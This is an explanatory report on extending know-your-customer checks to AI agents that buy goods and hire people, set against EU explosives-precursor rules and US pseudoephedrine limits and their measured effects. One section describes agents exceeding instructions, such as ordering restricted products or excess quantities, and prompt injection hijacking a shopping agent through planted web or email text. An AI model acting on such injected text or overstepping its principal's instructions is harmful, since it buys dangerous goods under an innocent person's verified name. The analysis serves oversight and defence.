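# Know-your-customer rules for AI agents that buy goods and hire people

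## How AI agents buy and hire, and what a customer check consists of

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule is a legal duty to establish who a customer is, and often why they want the service, before dealing with them. Banks have followed such rules for decades. Many governments put a similar duty on sellers of precursors, which are chemicals with ordinary uses that can also be made into explosives or illegal drugs. These rules developed for customers who visit a shop or fill in a form themselves. An AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that takes actions to pursue a goal someone has set, can now choose, order and pay for goods on a customer's behalf, and can post paid jobs for people to do. Extending customer checks to these transactions requires deciding which purchases to cover, how to link an agent to a person responsible for it, how to spot a suspicious order, and which company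 should do the checking.

Shopping agents are already a mass-market product. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that people talk to in its own app or in WhatsApp, in the United States on 8 September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*), and the figure had passed 11 million by 9 November (Ingham, 2026, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*). Muse reached Britain later that month. OpenAI released a rival product, Dots, in September to subscribers on a $100-a-month plan, and on 2 December opened it to people paying $20 a month, and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Dots work inside ChatGPT and can browse the web, send emails and make purchases,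 depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

Shopping is a large part of what people do with these agents. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that shopping is the most common use of Muse, that more than a quarter of the people using it shop with it, and that the average purchase is over $200. If "people using it" means everyone with an account, more than 2.5 million people had shopped through Muse by late October. If it means only those active on a given day, about a quarter of account holders, the number is closer to 600,000. In the first week, volumes so far exceeded expectations that Meta had to work with Stripe, which handles Muse's payments, to raise credit limits. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee on the sales that Muse helps them make.

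### One purchase, from instruction to delivery

Suppose a customer asks Muse for a pair of trail running shoes. The customer is the principal: the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Muse runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud, with its own browser, and can go on comparing shoes after the customer has closed the app. It settles on a pair at $120, plus $11 for shipping. (The prices come from a worked example in Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a guide for developers who connect agents to Link, Stripe's digital wallet.)

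The agent must then send Link a spend request with the amount, the seller's name and web address, and an explanation, at least 100 characters long, of what it is buying and why. If the customer approves within 30 minutes, Link issues a single-use card number with the customer's name and billing address, and the agent enters these details in the shop's ordinary checkout form. The customer's real card number stays with Link. If the shop tries to charge more than $131, the agent must get a new approval. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link directly, Stripe lets Muse pay with the customer's saved payment method instead of a one-time card. A carrier then delivers the shoes to the customer's door.

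Meta has two roles in this order. It is the model provider, the company that runs or releases the AI model inside the agent, and the deployer, the company or person that turns a model into a working agent and runs it. These are often different firms. *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (Stern and Greenwood) discusses a company that offers customers a shopping app powered by someone else's language model. In that arrangement, the model provider may have no dealings with the shopper. Link, the card networks and the banks behind them make up the payment rail, the system that moves the money. There may also be a platform, the marketplace where an agent finds sellers or workers, and platforms differ on whether to let agents in. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, agreed in September to let Muse check out in those shops, while Amazon blocked Muse from its retail site (Albu, 2026, *Meta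 partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*).

| Party | In the shoe order | What it is in a position to know |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The customer | What the shoes are for |
| Model provider and deployer | Meta | The customer's account and, depending on how it builds the agent, the instruction itself |
| Payment rail | Link, the card network and the banks | The customer's name and address, the amount, the seller, the reason the agent gave |
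| Platform | Shopify, if the shop runs on it | This order, and orders at its other shops |
| Merchant | The shoe shop | The goods, and the names and addresses on the order |
| Carrier | The parcel company | Where the box went |

No single company has all the information about an agent's purchase. The shop knows what it sold but not why the customer wanted it. Meta is better placed to know why, but it is building a version of Muse's cloud computer that will encrypt everything with a key only the customer holds. Zuckerberg says even Meta will not be able to see the content. Link, the payment rail, may see the most activity across agents, because it also handles payments for Grok Bot and Instinct, two of Muse's competitors. In *Stripe's AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge*, Yang describes card companies as uneasy about how much of this business runs through Stripe. Merchants also have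 trouble telling these customers from other automated traffic, and Rijo points out that a shop that blocks agents now faces a buyer it cannot distinguish from a bot.

Hiring a person follows much the same chain. The principal wants something done in the physical world, such as having a parcel collected and photographed. The agent posts a description of the task on a platform such as RentAHuman, where agents offer people paid work, then chooses someone and pays them when the job is done. The worker takes the merchant's place in the chain and often does the carrier's job too. But unlike a chemical supplier, which knows what its product can do, a worker may see only one harmless-looking piece of a larger job. The worker can also be injured during an errand, or held legally responsible for it, when only the principal knows its purpose.

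An AI agent is software and not a legal entity, as Stern and Greenwood stress, so it cannot be liable for anything it buys. A customer check therefore has to find a person or company that is responsible for the agent.

### The four parts of a customer check

KYC began in US banking law. According to Nover's *Banking rules are coming to AI*, the federal government started to monitor who was using banks for illicit purposes with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, made banks develop more thorough customer identification programs. Under a 2003 regulation, a bank collects a customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number before it opens an account, then verifies their identity. The rules were aimed at money laundering, terrorist financing and people under sanctions. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed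 that cloud computing companies also collect bank-style information about their customers, partly to stop hostile foreign groups from training large AI models on American machines.

People talk about "doing KYC" as if it were one act. It has four parts, and a rule can require some of them without the others:

1. Identifying the buyer: the customer states who they are.
2. Verifying the identity: the business tests that statement against evidence, such as a passport or an official database.
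3. Asking about purpose: the customer explains what the goods or the account are for, and the business judges whether the answer makes sense.
4. Keeping records and reporting: the business stores what it learned and, if something gives grounds for suspicion, sends a notice to an authority (a suspicious transaction report).

The shoe order contains something resembling each part, though Stripe and Meta built these steps to make payment work, not to catch dangerous buyers. The one-time card identifies the customer by name and billing address. Link verifies some customers by holding up a purchase until they prove their identity, in some cases with a Social Security number. For the rest, the assurance comes from the bank that issued the customer's real card, which checked them when they opened the account, perhaps years ago. That is reasonable for a pair of shoes. It is decent evidence that the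 cardholder exists, but much weaker evidence that the cardholder is instructing the agent.

The process resembles KYC least in how it handles purpose. The agent must write a reason for the purchase, and 100 characters is more explanation than most shops ask for. But the agent writes it to help the customer decide whether to approve. In Stripe's sample text for the shoes, the agent writes that the customer chose them after comparing three options. A chemical supplier couldn't learn from a sentence like that what the customer intends to do with the product, because it only explains why they chose it.

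Records, however, are plentiful. Link logs every transaction, and Meta shows the customer an audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do, which is probably more detail than any human shopper leaves behind. Stripe also invites agents to report how each purchase went, although its aim is to find out which checkout pages cause agents to fail. A suspicious transaction report differs from these records because someone has to look at an order, or a series of orders, and decide that an authority should be told.

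Payment companies have recently added a check called "know your agent", or KYA, which establishes which agent is acting, for whom and within what limits. In *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026), Zhuoqun Bian, president of the Chinese technology firm Ant Digital Technologies, described it as three questions: who is the agent, who does it belong to, and who authorised it? In September 2026 Bian's sister company Ant International began work with Mastercard and Visa on a shared framework, so that card networks, wallets and marketplaces can recognise one another's trusted agents. Bian also said that firms need to know their agents much more than their customers. That may be right for disputed payments, but it is hard to accept for dangerous goods, because a genuine, authorised agent acting within its limits can still be buying for someone nobody has checked.

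### Three ways an agent's purchase can do harm

How much a customer check can achieve depends on how the harm comes about.

The most familiar case is a principal who means harm. Someone wants a restricted chemical and tells an agent to get it, perhaps in small amounts from several shops. KYC rules were made for this case, and here knowing the principal's identity can deter, because a buyer who has shown a passport knows that the police can find them. A verified name also lets the seller check a register of licence holders and refuse anyone who isn't on it. The deterrent has well-known limits. A person who wants to stay hidden can use a straw buyer, who buys in their own name on that person's behalf, and the threat of prosecution does little to deter someone who doesn't expect to be around for the trial. Agents also give the principal a new excuse, which is that the software misunderstood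 or somebody hijacked it. A record of what the principal asked for might rebut that excuse, but a name can't, so deterrence with agents depends on keeping the instructions as well as the identity.

An agent can also go beyond its instructions. A teacher might ask one to restock a school laboratory, and it might order ten times the usual quantity, or a stronger version of a product that needs a licence. In Meta's *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) wrote that any agent of this kind "will still make mistakes". Nobody intends such an order, so there is hardly anyone to deter. Knowing who the principal is mainly helps afterwards, when an investigator needs to find out whom to call, where the goods are and whose account holds the log. It may also help a little beforehand, because people who expect to answer for their agent's orders have a reason to read the approval requests. But prevention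 depends mostly on how the deployer and the payment rail build the system. Link, for example, can cap what an agent spends per purchase, per day and per thirty days. A low cap doesn't rule out a dangerous order, though, because the price of a pair of running shoes may also buy a worrying quantity of some chemicals.

An outsider can also take over the agent, usually through prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in a web page or an email and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. Meta pays security researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single Muse user. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* says that developers cannot yet reliably detect these attacks and that, until they can, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and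 it can change things or communicate with the outside world. A shopping agent often needs all three, because it reads strangers' web pages, can use the customer's accounts and spends money. Meta advises that such an agent should not run without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

Knowing the principal's identity does little against this kind of harm, because the name on the order is the victim's. An attacker might even prefer a victim with a thoroughly verified account, since that person's orders would look less suspicious. An investigator can start from the victim's log, which may show the page the agent read just before it went wrong, but tracing the attacker from that page is ordinary cybercrime work, and the customer check adds little to it.

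Customer approval offers better protection against a takeover, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that when an agent pays with a one-time card, it supplies the seller's name, the web address and the explanation for the purchase, so a customer checking for a hijacked agent has to rely on what that agent wrote. (Where the shop accepts Link's own payment tokens, Stripe identifies the seller itself, which should be harder to fake.) The second is that approval is becoming optional. Stripe wrote in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that every request needed the person's review, and that it planned to let people choose when agents could act without it. Link customers can now either approve each purchase or approve a budget and leave the rest to the agent. Under a budget, an attacker's order could go through under a real, verified name without anyone reviewing it. Muse still stops for approval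 of every purchase, even at a shop the customer has already connected, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

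## How precursor rules identify buyers and use retailers' reports

The European Union controls explosives precursors mainly by restricting who may have them. The United States lets almost anyone buy pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that illegal laboratories turn into methamphetamine, but limits how much each person may buy per day and per month. Both systems require shops to check identity documents and keep records. Lawmakers designed both mainly for customers who shop in person, with extra steps for remote orders.

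### The EU's two lists of chemicals

The EU has restricted sales of explosives precursors since 2014. Terrorists continued to use homemade explosives, and the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists attacks in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon between 2015 and 2019. In February 2021, the EU replaced its first law with a stricter one, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019). It applies to sellers in every member state and to sellers elsewhere who supply customers in the EU. The Commission, the EU's executive arm, is now reviewing it.

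The Regulation lists nine *restricted* precursors and nine *reportable* ones. Members of the public may not have a restricted precursor above a set strength. Anyone can buy a reportable precursor without showing a document, but the seller must tell the authorities if the purchase looks suspicious.

Whether a private customer can buy a precursor can depend on its concentration. A shop can sell sulphuric acid, which car batteries contain, to anyone at up to 15% by weight. Above 15%, it counts as a restricted precursor, and a private customer needs a licence, if their country offers one. Above 40%, no private customer in the EU can have it, even with a licence. The duty to report suspicious purchases covers weak acid too, and exempts only mixtures of more than five ingredients in which each listed substance makes up less than 1%.

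The Regulation defines a member of the general public as any person or company acting for purposes unconnected with their trade, business or profession, so the same person could be a member of the public for one purchase and a professional user for another. A chemist who wants acid for a hobby is a member of the public, while a part-time farmer who needs a restricted fertiliser for the fields is a professional user.

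The ban applies to both sides of a sale. Sellers must not supply restricted precursors to the public, even as a gift, and members of the public must not bring them into a country, keep them or use them. A member of the public who manages to buy one is still breaking the law for as long as they keep it.

### Licences for private buyers

Member states can relax the ban by issuing licences, but only for four of the nine restricted substances. The European Union excluded most of the others because, according to the Regulation's preamble, private individuals have no legitimate use for them at high strength.

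A public authority must consider whether each applicant demonstrably needs the substance for a legitimate purpose, whether a weaker or different product would do, and how the applicant plans to store it. It must also check the applicant's background, including criminal convictions anywhere in the EU. The authority requests conviction records from other member states through a system that links national criminal records, and they have ten working days to reply. According to the preamble, when a company applies, the authority should also look at the people who run it, which should make it harder for someone with a record to apply through a new firm.

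The authority must refuse a licence if it has reasonable grounds to doubt the stated use or the applicant's intentions. A licence lasts three years at most, and the authority can limit it to a single use. It can also ask the holder to prove that the original conditions still hold, and suspend or revoke the licence if they don't.

Most EU member states prohibit private purchases instead of licensing them. The European Commission's list of national measures, dated November 2025, shows prohibitions in 16 of the 27 states, including France, Italy and Poland. Eight have a licensing system: Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia and Sweden. For Austria, Germany and Spain, the list cites a statute without indicating which approach it takes. Some entries may be out of date because several countries have sent no further information.

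Among the countries that issue licences, Sweden licenses four substances, Slovakia three and Portugal only one. A country may recognise another's licences but doesn't have to. An agent comparing suppliers across Europe would therefore need to know the country where its principal plans to use the chemical, and whether that country accepts the principal's licence.

### What the seller checks

The authority has already judged whether a licence holder should have the chemical, but the seller must still check the customer's proof of identity and licence at every sale and assess whether both look authentic. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) advise sellers to confirm that the two documents name the same person and that the substance, strength and quantity match the licence.

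The seller then writes the amount on the licence, so the next seller can see whether recent purchases add up to more than the holder may keep. The seller must also keep the buyer's identity and licence details, including at least the name and both document numbers, for 18 months. The preamble's reason is that someone may make or use an explosive long after buying the ingredients.

A business customer doesn't need a licence, so the seller has to do some of the investigating. It must ask for:

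- proof of identity of the individual entitled to represent the customer;
- the customer's trade, with its company name, address and tax or registration number, if it has one;
- the intended use of the chemical.

The seller must then judge whether the intended use fits the buyer's trade. A metal-finishing firm could plausibly need strong acid, but a hairdresser would have to explain why it wanted the same acid. If the seller has reasonable grounds to doubt that the purpose is legitimate, it may refuse the sale, and it must report the attempt. The seller keeps the details for 18 months, as it does for private buyers.

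The Regulation includes a model form for this, the customer's statement. The signer gives their own name and identity document, and declares that they are the "authorised representative" of a company, which the form calls the "principal". They state the product's amount, strength and intended use, and promise to pass it on only to someone who makes a similar declaration.

Knowing a company's details doesn't prove that someone is authorized to buy for it. The guidelines give the example of a university student who knows the university's address and tax number, and understands the chemicals well enough to sound like a professional, but probably has no authority to order them. They suggest that a representative should be able to show confirmation from the employer. An AI agent could recite a company's details at least as convincingly as the student, so this advice seems even more useful when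 an agent places the order.

Sellers don't have to repeat the full business check for a regular customer they have checked within the past year, unless the new order differs significantly from earlier ones. According to the guidelines, signs of a significant difference include a much larger quantity without a logical explanation, or a change of address, delivery method, payment method or contact details. This exemption saves a lot of paperwork, but someone who takes over a regular customer's account could place an ordinary-looking order without facing the full check.

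The same rules apply to remote orders. The guidelines recommend that the seller ask for a scan of the customer's identity document, and of the licence if the customer is a private person, before completing the sale. The seller can also use an electronic identity scheme that meets EU standards. It must finish the check before delivering the product.

For a private buyer, the courier should compare the customer's face with the photo and the document number with the one on the licence, and must not leave the parcel with anyone else. The seller is still responsible if the courier skips these checks. They would work much the same way if an agent had placed the order, because a licensed human would still have to accept the parcel in person.

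The seller must be able to show inspectors that its sales staff know which products contain listed substances and what the rules require. To remind them, the guidelines suggest putting a warning in the barcode, or placing dummy packages on the shelves so that someone has to fetch the real product from the storeroom. An online shop can't use dummy packages, so the warning has to be in its software.

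### Reports to the authorities

The identity checks apply only to restricted precursors. Reporting applies to both lists, and to every kind of customer.

A transaction is suspicious if the circumstances, taken together, give reasonable grounds to suspect that someone intends to use the substance to make explosives illegally. The Regulation lists some warning signs, such as a buyer who can't plausibly explain what the product is for, but the seller decides whether a transaction is suspicious. Sellers must also have procedures for detecting such transactions, suited to the way they do business, so a small hardware shop doesn't need the same system as a large website.

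A seller must report a transaction within 24 hours of considering it suspicious, even if the seller only notices an odd pattern while reviewing last month's sales. Sellers must also report suspicious attempts to buy that fail, which matters because a buyer turned away by one shop may try another.

A seller must refuse to sell a restricted precursor to a private buyer who has no licence, but may choose whether to refuse a suspicious order that is otherwise legal. The European Commission gives staff safety as a reason for allowing this choice, since a shop assistant who feels threatened can complete the sale and report it afterwards. An online seller has less reason to fear the customer and would presumably find it easier to refuse.

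The report must include the customer's identity, if possible, and the details that made the transaction suspicious. The guidelines suggest six kinds of information: personal details such as the name, a record of the transaction, the buyer's physical appearance, distinguishing features such as tattoos, camera footage, and the buyer's vehicle. Only the first two are available for online sales, so police looking for an online buyer rely much more on the name being correct.

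Reports go to a national contact point in the country where the sale or attempt took place. Each country must keep its contact point available day and night. Most contact points are police units. Germany has one in each of its 16 states, and in the Netherlands the tax department runs the contact point with the national police.

Sellers, professional users and private licence holders must also report significant disappearances and thefts within 24 hours of discovering them. A loss is significant if the amount is unusual in the circumstances. Routine shoplifting may not qualify, but the guidelines tell anyone in doubt to ask the contact point.

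Sellers don't report ordinary sales, but they keep records that inspectors or the police can ask for. The Regulation doesn't set up a common register of purchases, so if a business buys from five suppliers, each may have records of only its own sales. A private buyer's licence partly fills that gap, because earlier purchases should appear on it.

### Online marketplaces

Marketplaces have lighter duties. The European Union describes them in the preamble as "mere intermediaries" and says they should not have to verify buyers' identities or licences. Whoever sells the chemical through the site remains responsible for those checks.

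A marketplace must tell its sellers about their obligations and help them comply, for example by offering a tool for checking whether a licence is authentic. It must also detect suspicious transactions and report them within 24 hours, the same deadline that sellers have. Lawmakers added this duty because marketplaces had become an important way for people, including terrorists, to buy chemicals.

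The preamble rules out a general duty for a marketplace to monitor everything on its site, and protects one that misses a suspicious order despite having reasonable procedures. The guidelines suggest that marketplaces run automated searches for the names of listed substances, have trained people review the results, and give sellers a button to flag an order.

The definition of a marketplace also covers an intermediary that lets buyers and sellers complete transactions on a seller's own website, if that site uses the intermediary's computing services. Shopify, for example, might qualify, and would then have to look for suspicious chemical orders across many shops that each see only their own customers.

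Draft EU rules on drug precursors would require online marketplaces to verify sellers' authorisations before a listing goes live, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026).

### Cold medicine in the United States

Most people may never buy a particular explosives precursor, but millions have an ordinary reason to buy pseudoephedrine, which relieves a blocked nose. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 therefore left it available without a prescription under federal law, but required stores to keep it where customers could not reach it themselves.

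A purchase at a pharmacy goes like this:

1. The customer asks for the medicine, which the shop must keep behind the counter or in a locked cabinet.
2. The customer shows photo identification.
3. The customer enters their name and address and the date and time in a logbook, and signs it. Staff check the name against the identification and record the product and quantity.
4. The shop keeps the entry for at least two years.

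The logbook must include a warning to customers that a false entry can be a federal crime. Staff don't have to ask why someone wants the medicine. A single-dose package with no more than 60 milligrams of pseudoephedrine doesn't need a logbook entry.

Federal law sets two main limits, both measured by the weight of the drug itself, not the tablet. A shop may not sell one customer more than 3.6 grams in a day, and a customer may not buy more than 9 grams in 30 days. Someone who took the full adult dose every day for a month would still be under the monthly limit, so it rarely stops a person with a cold from buying enough.

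The daily limit applies to the seller, while a buyer who exceeds the monthly limit commits an offence. A shop with a paper logbook can see its own sales but not what the customer bought at other shops. This makes it easier to get around the limits by split buying, or "smurfing" as police call it, which is dividing a large purchase among many buyers or shops so that each stays under a limit. Officers could find the pattern later by collecting and comparing logbooks, but by then the medicine was gone.

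The National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), a shared electronic log that most states now use, closes part of this gap. Medicine manufacturers pay for it, and the National Association of Drug Diversion Investigators provides it to states. The cashier enters or scans the customer's identification, and the system adds the new purchase to the customer's earlier purchases at participating shops, including those in other NPLEx states. If the total exceeds the limit, the system alerts the cashier to stop the sale. Staff can override the alert if they fear violence, much as a European shop assistant can complete a suspicious sale and report it afterwards.

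NPLEx also gives police far more data than the European system does. They can search purchases that nobody found suspicious and ask for an alert when a particular person buys. The drawback is that police can also search the names of a great many people who simply bought medicine for a cold.

The system can only add up purchases that it attributes to the same person. A customer who uses somebody else's identity document starts from zero, and so does each straw buyer. This method would carry over to AI agents fairly easily, because a computer already does the counting, but the system would need to add up purchases by principal. If each agent had its own allowance, a principal could get around the limit by starting another agent.

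Federal law also covers mail-order sales, which are closer to how an agent would buy. The limit is lower, at 7.5 grams in 30 days, and the seller must get a copy of the customer's photo identification and verify their identity before shipping. An agent could send that copy, which wouldn't by itself show that the person in the photo had asked for the medicine.

Some states have required more than a log. Oregon required a prescription from 2006 and Mississippi from 2010, until both dropped the requirement at the start of 2022. With a prescription, a doctor judges whether the patient needs the medicine, and the pharmacist checks the doctor's order before handing it over. This is a much stronger check on why someone is buying the medicine than a signature in a logbook, but everyone with a blocked nose must contact a doctor first. Arkansas and Indiana have an intermediate rule, under which the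 pharmacist judges whether a customer has a legitimate medical need.

### The British licence

Great Britain uses a licence, as Sweden does, but the British licence also covers certain poisons. Under the Poisons Act 1972, which Parliament amended in 2015 to include explosives precursors, a member of the public needs a Home Office licence to acquire, import, possess or use the controlled substances. Applicants state what they want the substance for, where they will keep it, and any criminal convictions or relevant health conditions. The seller checks the licence and the matching photo identification, then records the sale on the licence. Possessing a controlled substance without a licence can lead to two years in prison. Since October 2023, sellers have also had to ask business customers for proof of identity, their trade and the intended use, which brings the British rules close to the EU's.

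### The systems side by side

The systems differ in when and how they assess a buyer. In a licensing country, an official has weeks to decide about a person before they place any order. A seller with a business customer has to make a similar decision during the sale, with much less information. NPLEx replaces that judgement with a calculation, which is quick and consistent but doesn't take the buyer's purpose into account.

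The licence may be the easiest of these to adapt for agents, because the human can complete the slow application once and the agent can then present the licence many times. The seller would still need to know that the agent was acting for the licence holder, which none of the documents in the table below proves on its own.

| Rule | Whom the check identifies | Who checks | When | Who can refuse | Who receives the data |
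|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, private buyer in a licensing country | The licence holder | A public authority, then the seller | At application, then at every purchase | The authority; the seller, who must refuse without a valid licence | The seller keeps it for 18 months, open to inspectors and police; the contact point receives suspicious transaction reports |
| EU, business buyer | The business and the individual who represents it | The seller | At every purchase, or once a year if orders stay similar | The seller | As for private buyers |
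| EU, sale through a marketplace | The same buyer as in a direct sale | The seller, with tools or other help from the marketplace | As in a direct sale | The seller; also the marketplace, if the order is suspicious | The seller keeps the sale record; the contact point receives reports from either company |
| US, paper logbook | The person at the counter | Shop staff | At every purchase | The shop | The shop keeps it for at least two years; police can ask to see it |
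| US, NPLEx | The person at the counter | Shop staff, using the shared log | At every purchase, before the sale goes through | The shop, when the system tells it to stop the sale | The shared log, which police can search |
| US, prescription only (Oregon and Mississippi until 2022) | The patient | A doctor, then a pharmacist | When the doctor prescribes and when the patient collects | The doctor or the pharmacist | The doctor and the pharmacy |
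| Great Britain, private buyer | The licence holder | The Home Office, then the seller | At application, then at every purchase | The Home Office; the seller, who must refuse without a valid licence | The Home Office holds the application; the seller records the sale on the licence; the authorities receive suspicious transaction reports |

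## How well precursor rules have worked

American limits on cold medicine reduced the number of small methamphetamine laboratories for a few years, but researchers have found little sign that the limits reduced drug use. European restrictions made explosives precursors harder to buy in shops. Nobody has been able to show how many attacks the restrictions prevented, although a report from one shop helped German police stop one.

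### Closing two large suppliers

The biggest measured effect on drug use came from action against wholesalers, a decade before federal law made pharmacies check identity documents. In 1995, US authorities shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the precursors for the country's illegal methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of the drug tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50%, admissions for drug treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%.

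The effect didn't last. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests nearly returned to theirs within eighteen. Dobkin and Nicosia also found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. Drug makers evidently found other suppliers. Still, the loss of two companies disrupted a whole market, which closing two pharmacies couldn't have done.

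### Sales limits and home laboratories

Most of the evidence on the later retail rules comes from *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The report uses police counts of "lab incidents", which include laboratories, dump sites, and finds of chemicals or glassware.

Oklahoma passed the first state law on retail sales of pseudoephedrine in 2004. More than 30 other states had followed by November 2005, and the federal limits came in 2006. Lab incidents fell by 71% between 2004 and 2007. They then more than doubled by 2010 but stayed well below the 2004 peak.

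| Lab incidents | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24,155 | 9,426 | 6,951 | 15,314 | 13,530 |
| Kentucky (electronic tracking from June 2008) | 622 | 336 | 310 | 1,359 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma (electronic tracking from 2006) | 914 | 223 | 114 | 880 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee (electronic tracking from 2006) | 2,369 | 903 | 603 | 2,153 | 2,326 |
| Oregon (prescription only from July 2006) | 632 | 67 | 43 | 21 | 11 |
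| Washington (borders Oregon) | 962 | 337 | 240 | 46 | 33 |
| Mississippi (prescription only from July 2010) | 561 | 299 | 182 | 937 | 321 |
| Alabama (borders Mississippi) | 803 | 273 | 249 | 719 | 293 |

The 2011 figures are probably too low. Federal money for cleaning up laboratories ran out for much of that year, and police had less reason to report what they found.

Police and other officials told GAO that the main reasons for the rise after 2007 were split buying and a simpler way of making the drug in small batches. The new method needed less medicine, so a buyer's monthly allowance went further. It also makes the counts harder to interpret, because a count that treats each small laboratory like a large one can rise even if total production doesn't. Of the laboratories whose capacity police recorded between 2008 and 2011, more than 87% could make less than two ounces at a time.

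A national fall in methamphetamine laboratories after a new law may have other causes. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014) compared states that restricted precursors at different times. They estimated that the restrictions reduced the number of laboratories in a state by 36%, about half the raw national fall. They found no evidence that people used less methamphetamine.

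Those two findings are consistent because home laboratories made only a small part of the supply. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) estimated around 2013 that Mexican organisations produced about 80% of the methamphetamine Americans used. Even if home laboratories made all the rest and nobody replaced the lost output, closing 36% of them would have removed only about 7% of the supply.

A rule that reduces the number of drug laboratories can be worthwhile even if drug users switch to an imported product, because the laboratories cause fires and severe burns and leave poisonous waste in homes. Police reports to the DEA list more than 21,000 children affected by them between 2002 and 2011. Tennessee alone took 1,625 children out of such homes in five years and spent about $70 million on their foster care.

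### The shared purchase log

GAO reports that NPLEx, the shared log that adds up a customer's purchases across shops, blocked about 435,000 sales in 2011 in the 11 states then using it. Customers in those states made about 15.5 million purchases that year, or about 36 for every sale blocked. The blocked sales contained more than 1.1 tonnes of pseudoephedrine. In the first seven months of 2012, with 17 states taking part, the system blocked another 500,000 sales.

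This total overstates how much medicine was kept from drug makers. Some of the customers were probably parents buying for a family with colds. The total also includes people who were too young to buy, or who were barred by law because of an earlier conviction for making the drug. And a customer who wanted the medicine to make the drug could send a friend to another shop.

GAO concluded that electronic tracking had not reduced lab incidents. In the three states that had used it longest, incidents rose almost fivefold between 2007 and 2011, from 1,027 to 5,090. In the rest of the country they rose by about 42%. Tracking is unlikely to have caused that difference, since states with a serious lab problem had more reason to adopt it. The comparison is also a poor test of blocking sales, because until Tennessee, one of the three, joined NPLEx in January 2012, its system showed police who had gone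 over the limit but didn't stop the sale. Tracking therefore failed to prevent a large rise, but the rise may have been even larger without it.

Blocking purchases can do little to stop an organised group, as one case shows. In 2012, a traffic stop in Tennessee led police to at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identity documents over nine months to buy over 664 grams of pseudoephedrine. The tracking system had blocked only one attempted purchase, of 2.4 grams.

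The false documents may not have gained the group much extra medicine. Under the federal limit of 9 grams in 30 days, eight people using their own names could have bought about 648 grams in the same period. The documents probably helped more with concealment, because the log would otherwise have shown the same eight customers buying the maximum every month. Better identity checks would have exposed this group, but a larger group with genuine documents could have bought just as much, and each member's purchases would have looked like treatment for a bad cold.

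The log was more useful to the police after they had a suspect. A drug task force in Tennessee set an alert on one person, got an email when that person bought medicine, and established that the buyer had sold it to a methamphetamine maker in Mississippi. Investigators in Iowa used the records to estimate how much medicine a suspect had diverted. But as false documents spread, prosecutors increasingly wanted an eyewitness as well, because a log entry proved only that somebody had shown a particular card.

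Blocking purchases also makes investigators' work harder. Under the older systems in Indiana and Tennessee, a person could commit an offence by exceeding the limit, and police could use that to get a search warrant. NPLEx stops the purchase, so the offence never happens and the buyer is harder to identify. Anyone designing a limit for AI agents will face the same choice between refusing an order at once and letting someone investigate first. Either choice is defensible for cold medicine, but letting the sale go ahead would be hard to justify for something that could kill many people.

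### Prescription rules in Oregon and Mississippi

Oregon has the lowest numbers in the table. Its lab incidents had already fallen by 63% from 2004 to 2005, before it required prescriptions, and they fell to 11 by 2011. GAO tried to separate the effect of the prescription rule from that earlier trend with a *difference-in-differences* model, which compares the change in Oregon with the change in states that had no such rule:

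effect = (Oregon after − Oregon before) − (other states after − other states before)

GAO modelled the logarithm of incidents per 100,000 people, so the result converts into a percentage change. It adjusted for other influences, including police numbers, drug arrests and distance from Mexico. The rule was associated with a 97% fall in incidents, which GAO summarised as more than 90%. Mississippi's rule was too recent for GAO to model.

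The estimate depends heavily on which states Oregon is compared with. Between 2006 and 2010, incidents fell by 69% in Oregon and rose by 62% nationally, but they fell by 86% in neighboring Washington, which didn't require prescriptions. GAO's model allowed for some regions having more laboratories than others, but not for a downward trend that only western states shared. Such a trend would show up as an effect of Oregon's rule.

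In a second test, GAO compared Oregon with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mixture of other states chosen to resemble Oregon before the rule. This also pointed to a fall. GAO didn't find the same reduction when it ran the test as if Washington, Idaho or Nevada had adopted the rule, which is some evidence that Oregon's result wasn't chance. However, the mixture matched Oregon too poorly before 2006 for GAO to measure the size of the effect. Two earlier studies that GAO discusses, by Cunningham and colleagues (2012) and by Stomberg and Sharma (2012), had not found a significant fall due to the rule.

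In Mississippi, laboratory incidents fell by two thirds between 2009 and 2011. They also fell by more than half in Alabama, Arkansas and Louisiana, although Arkansas tightened its own rules in 2011 and the shortage of clean-up money probably lowered the counts in all these states. Missouri allows a closer comparison because 63 of its cities and counties required prescriptions and the others didn't. From 2010 to 2011, incidents fell by nearly half in the south-eastern area where most of those places are, but rose by almost 7% statewide. Requiring prescriptions therefore probably reduced the number of laboratories, but the 97% estimate looks far too high.

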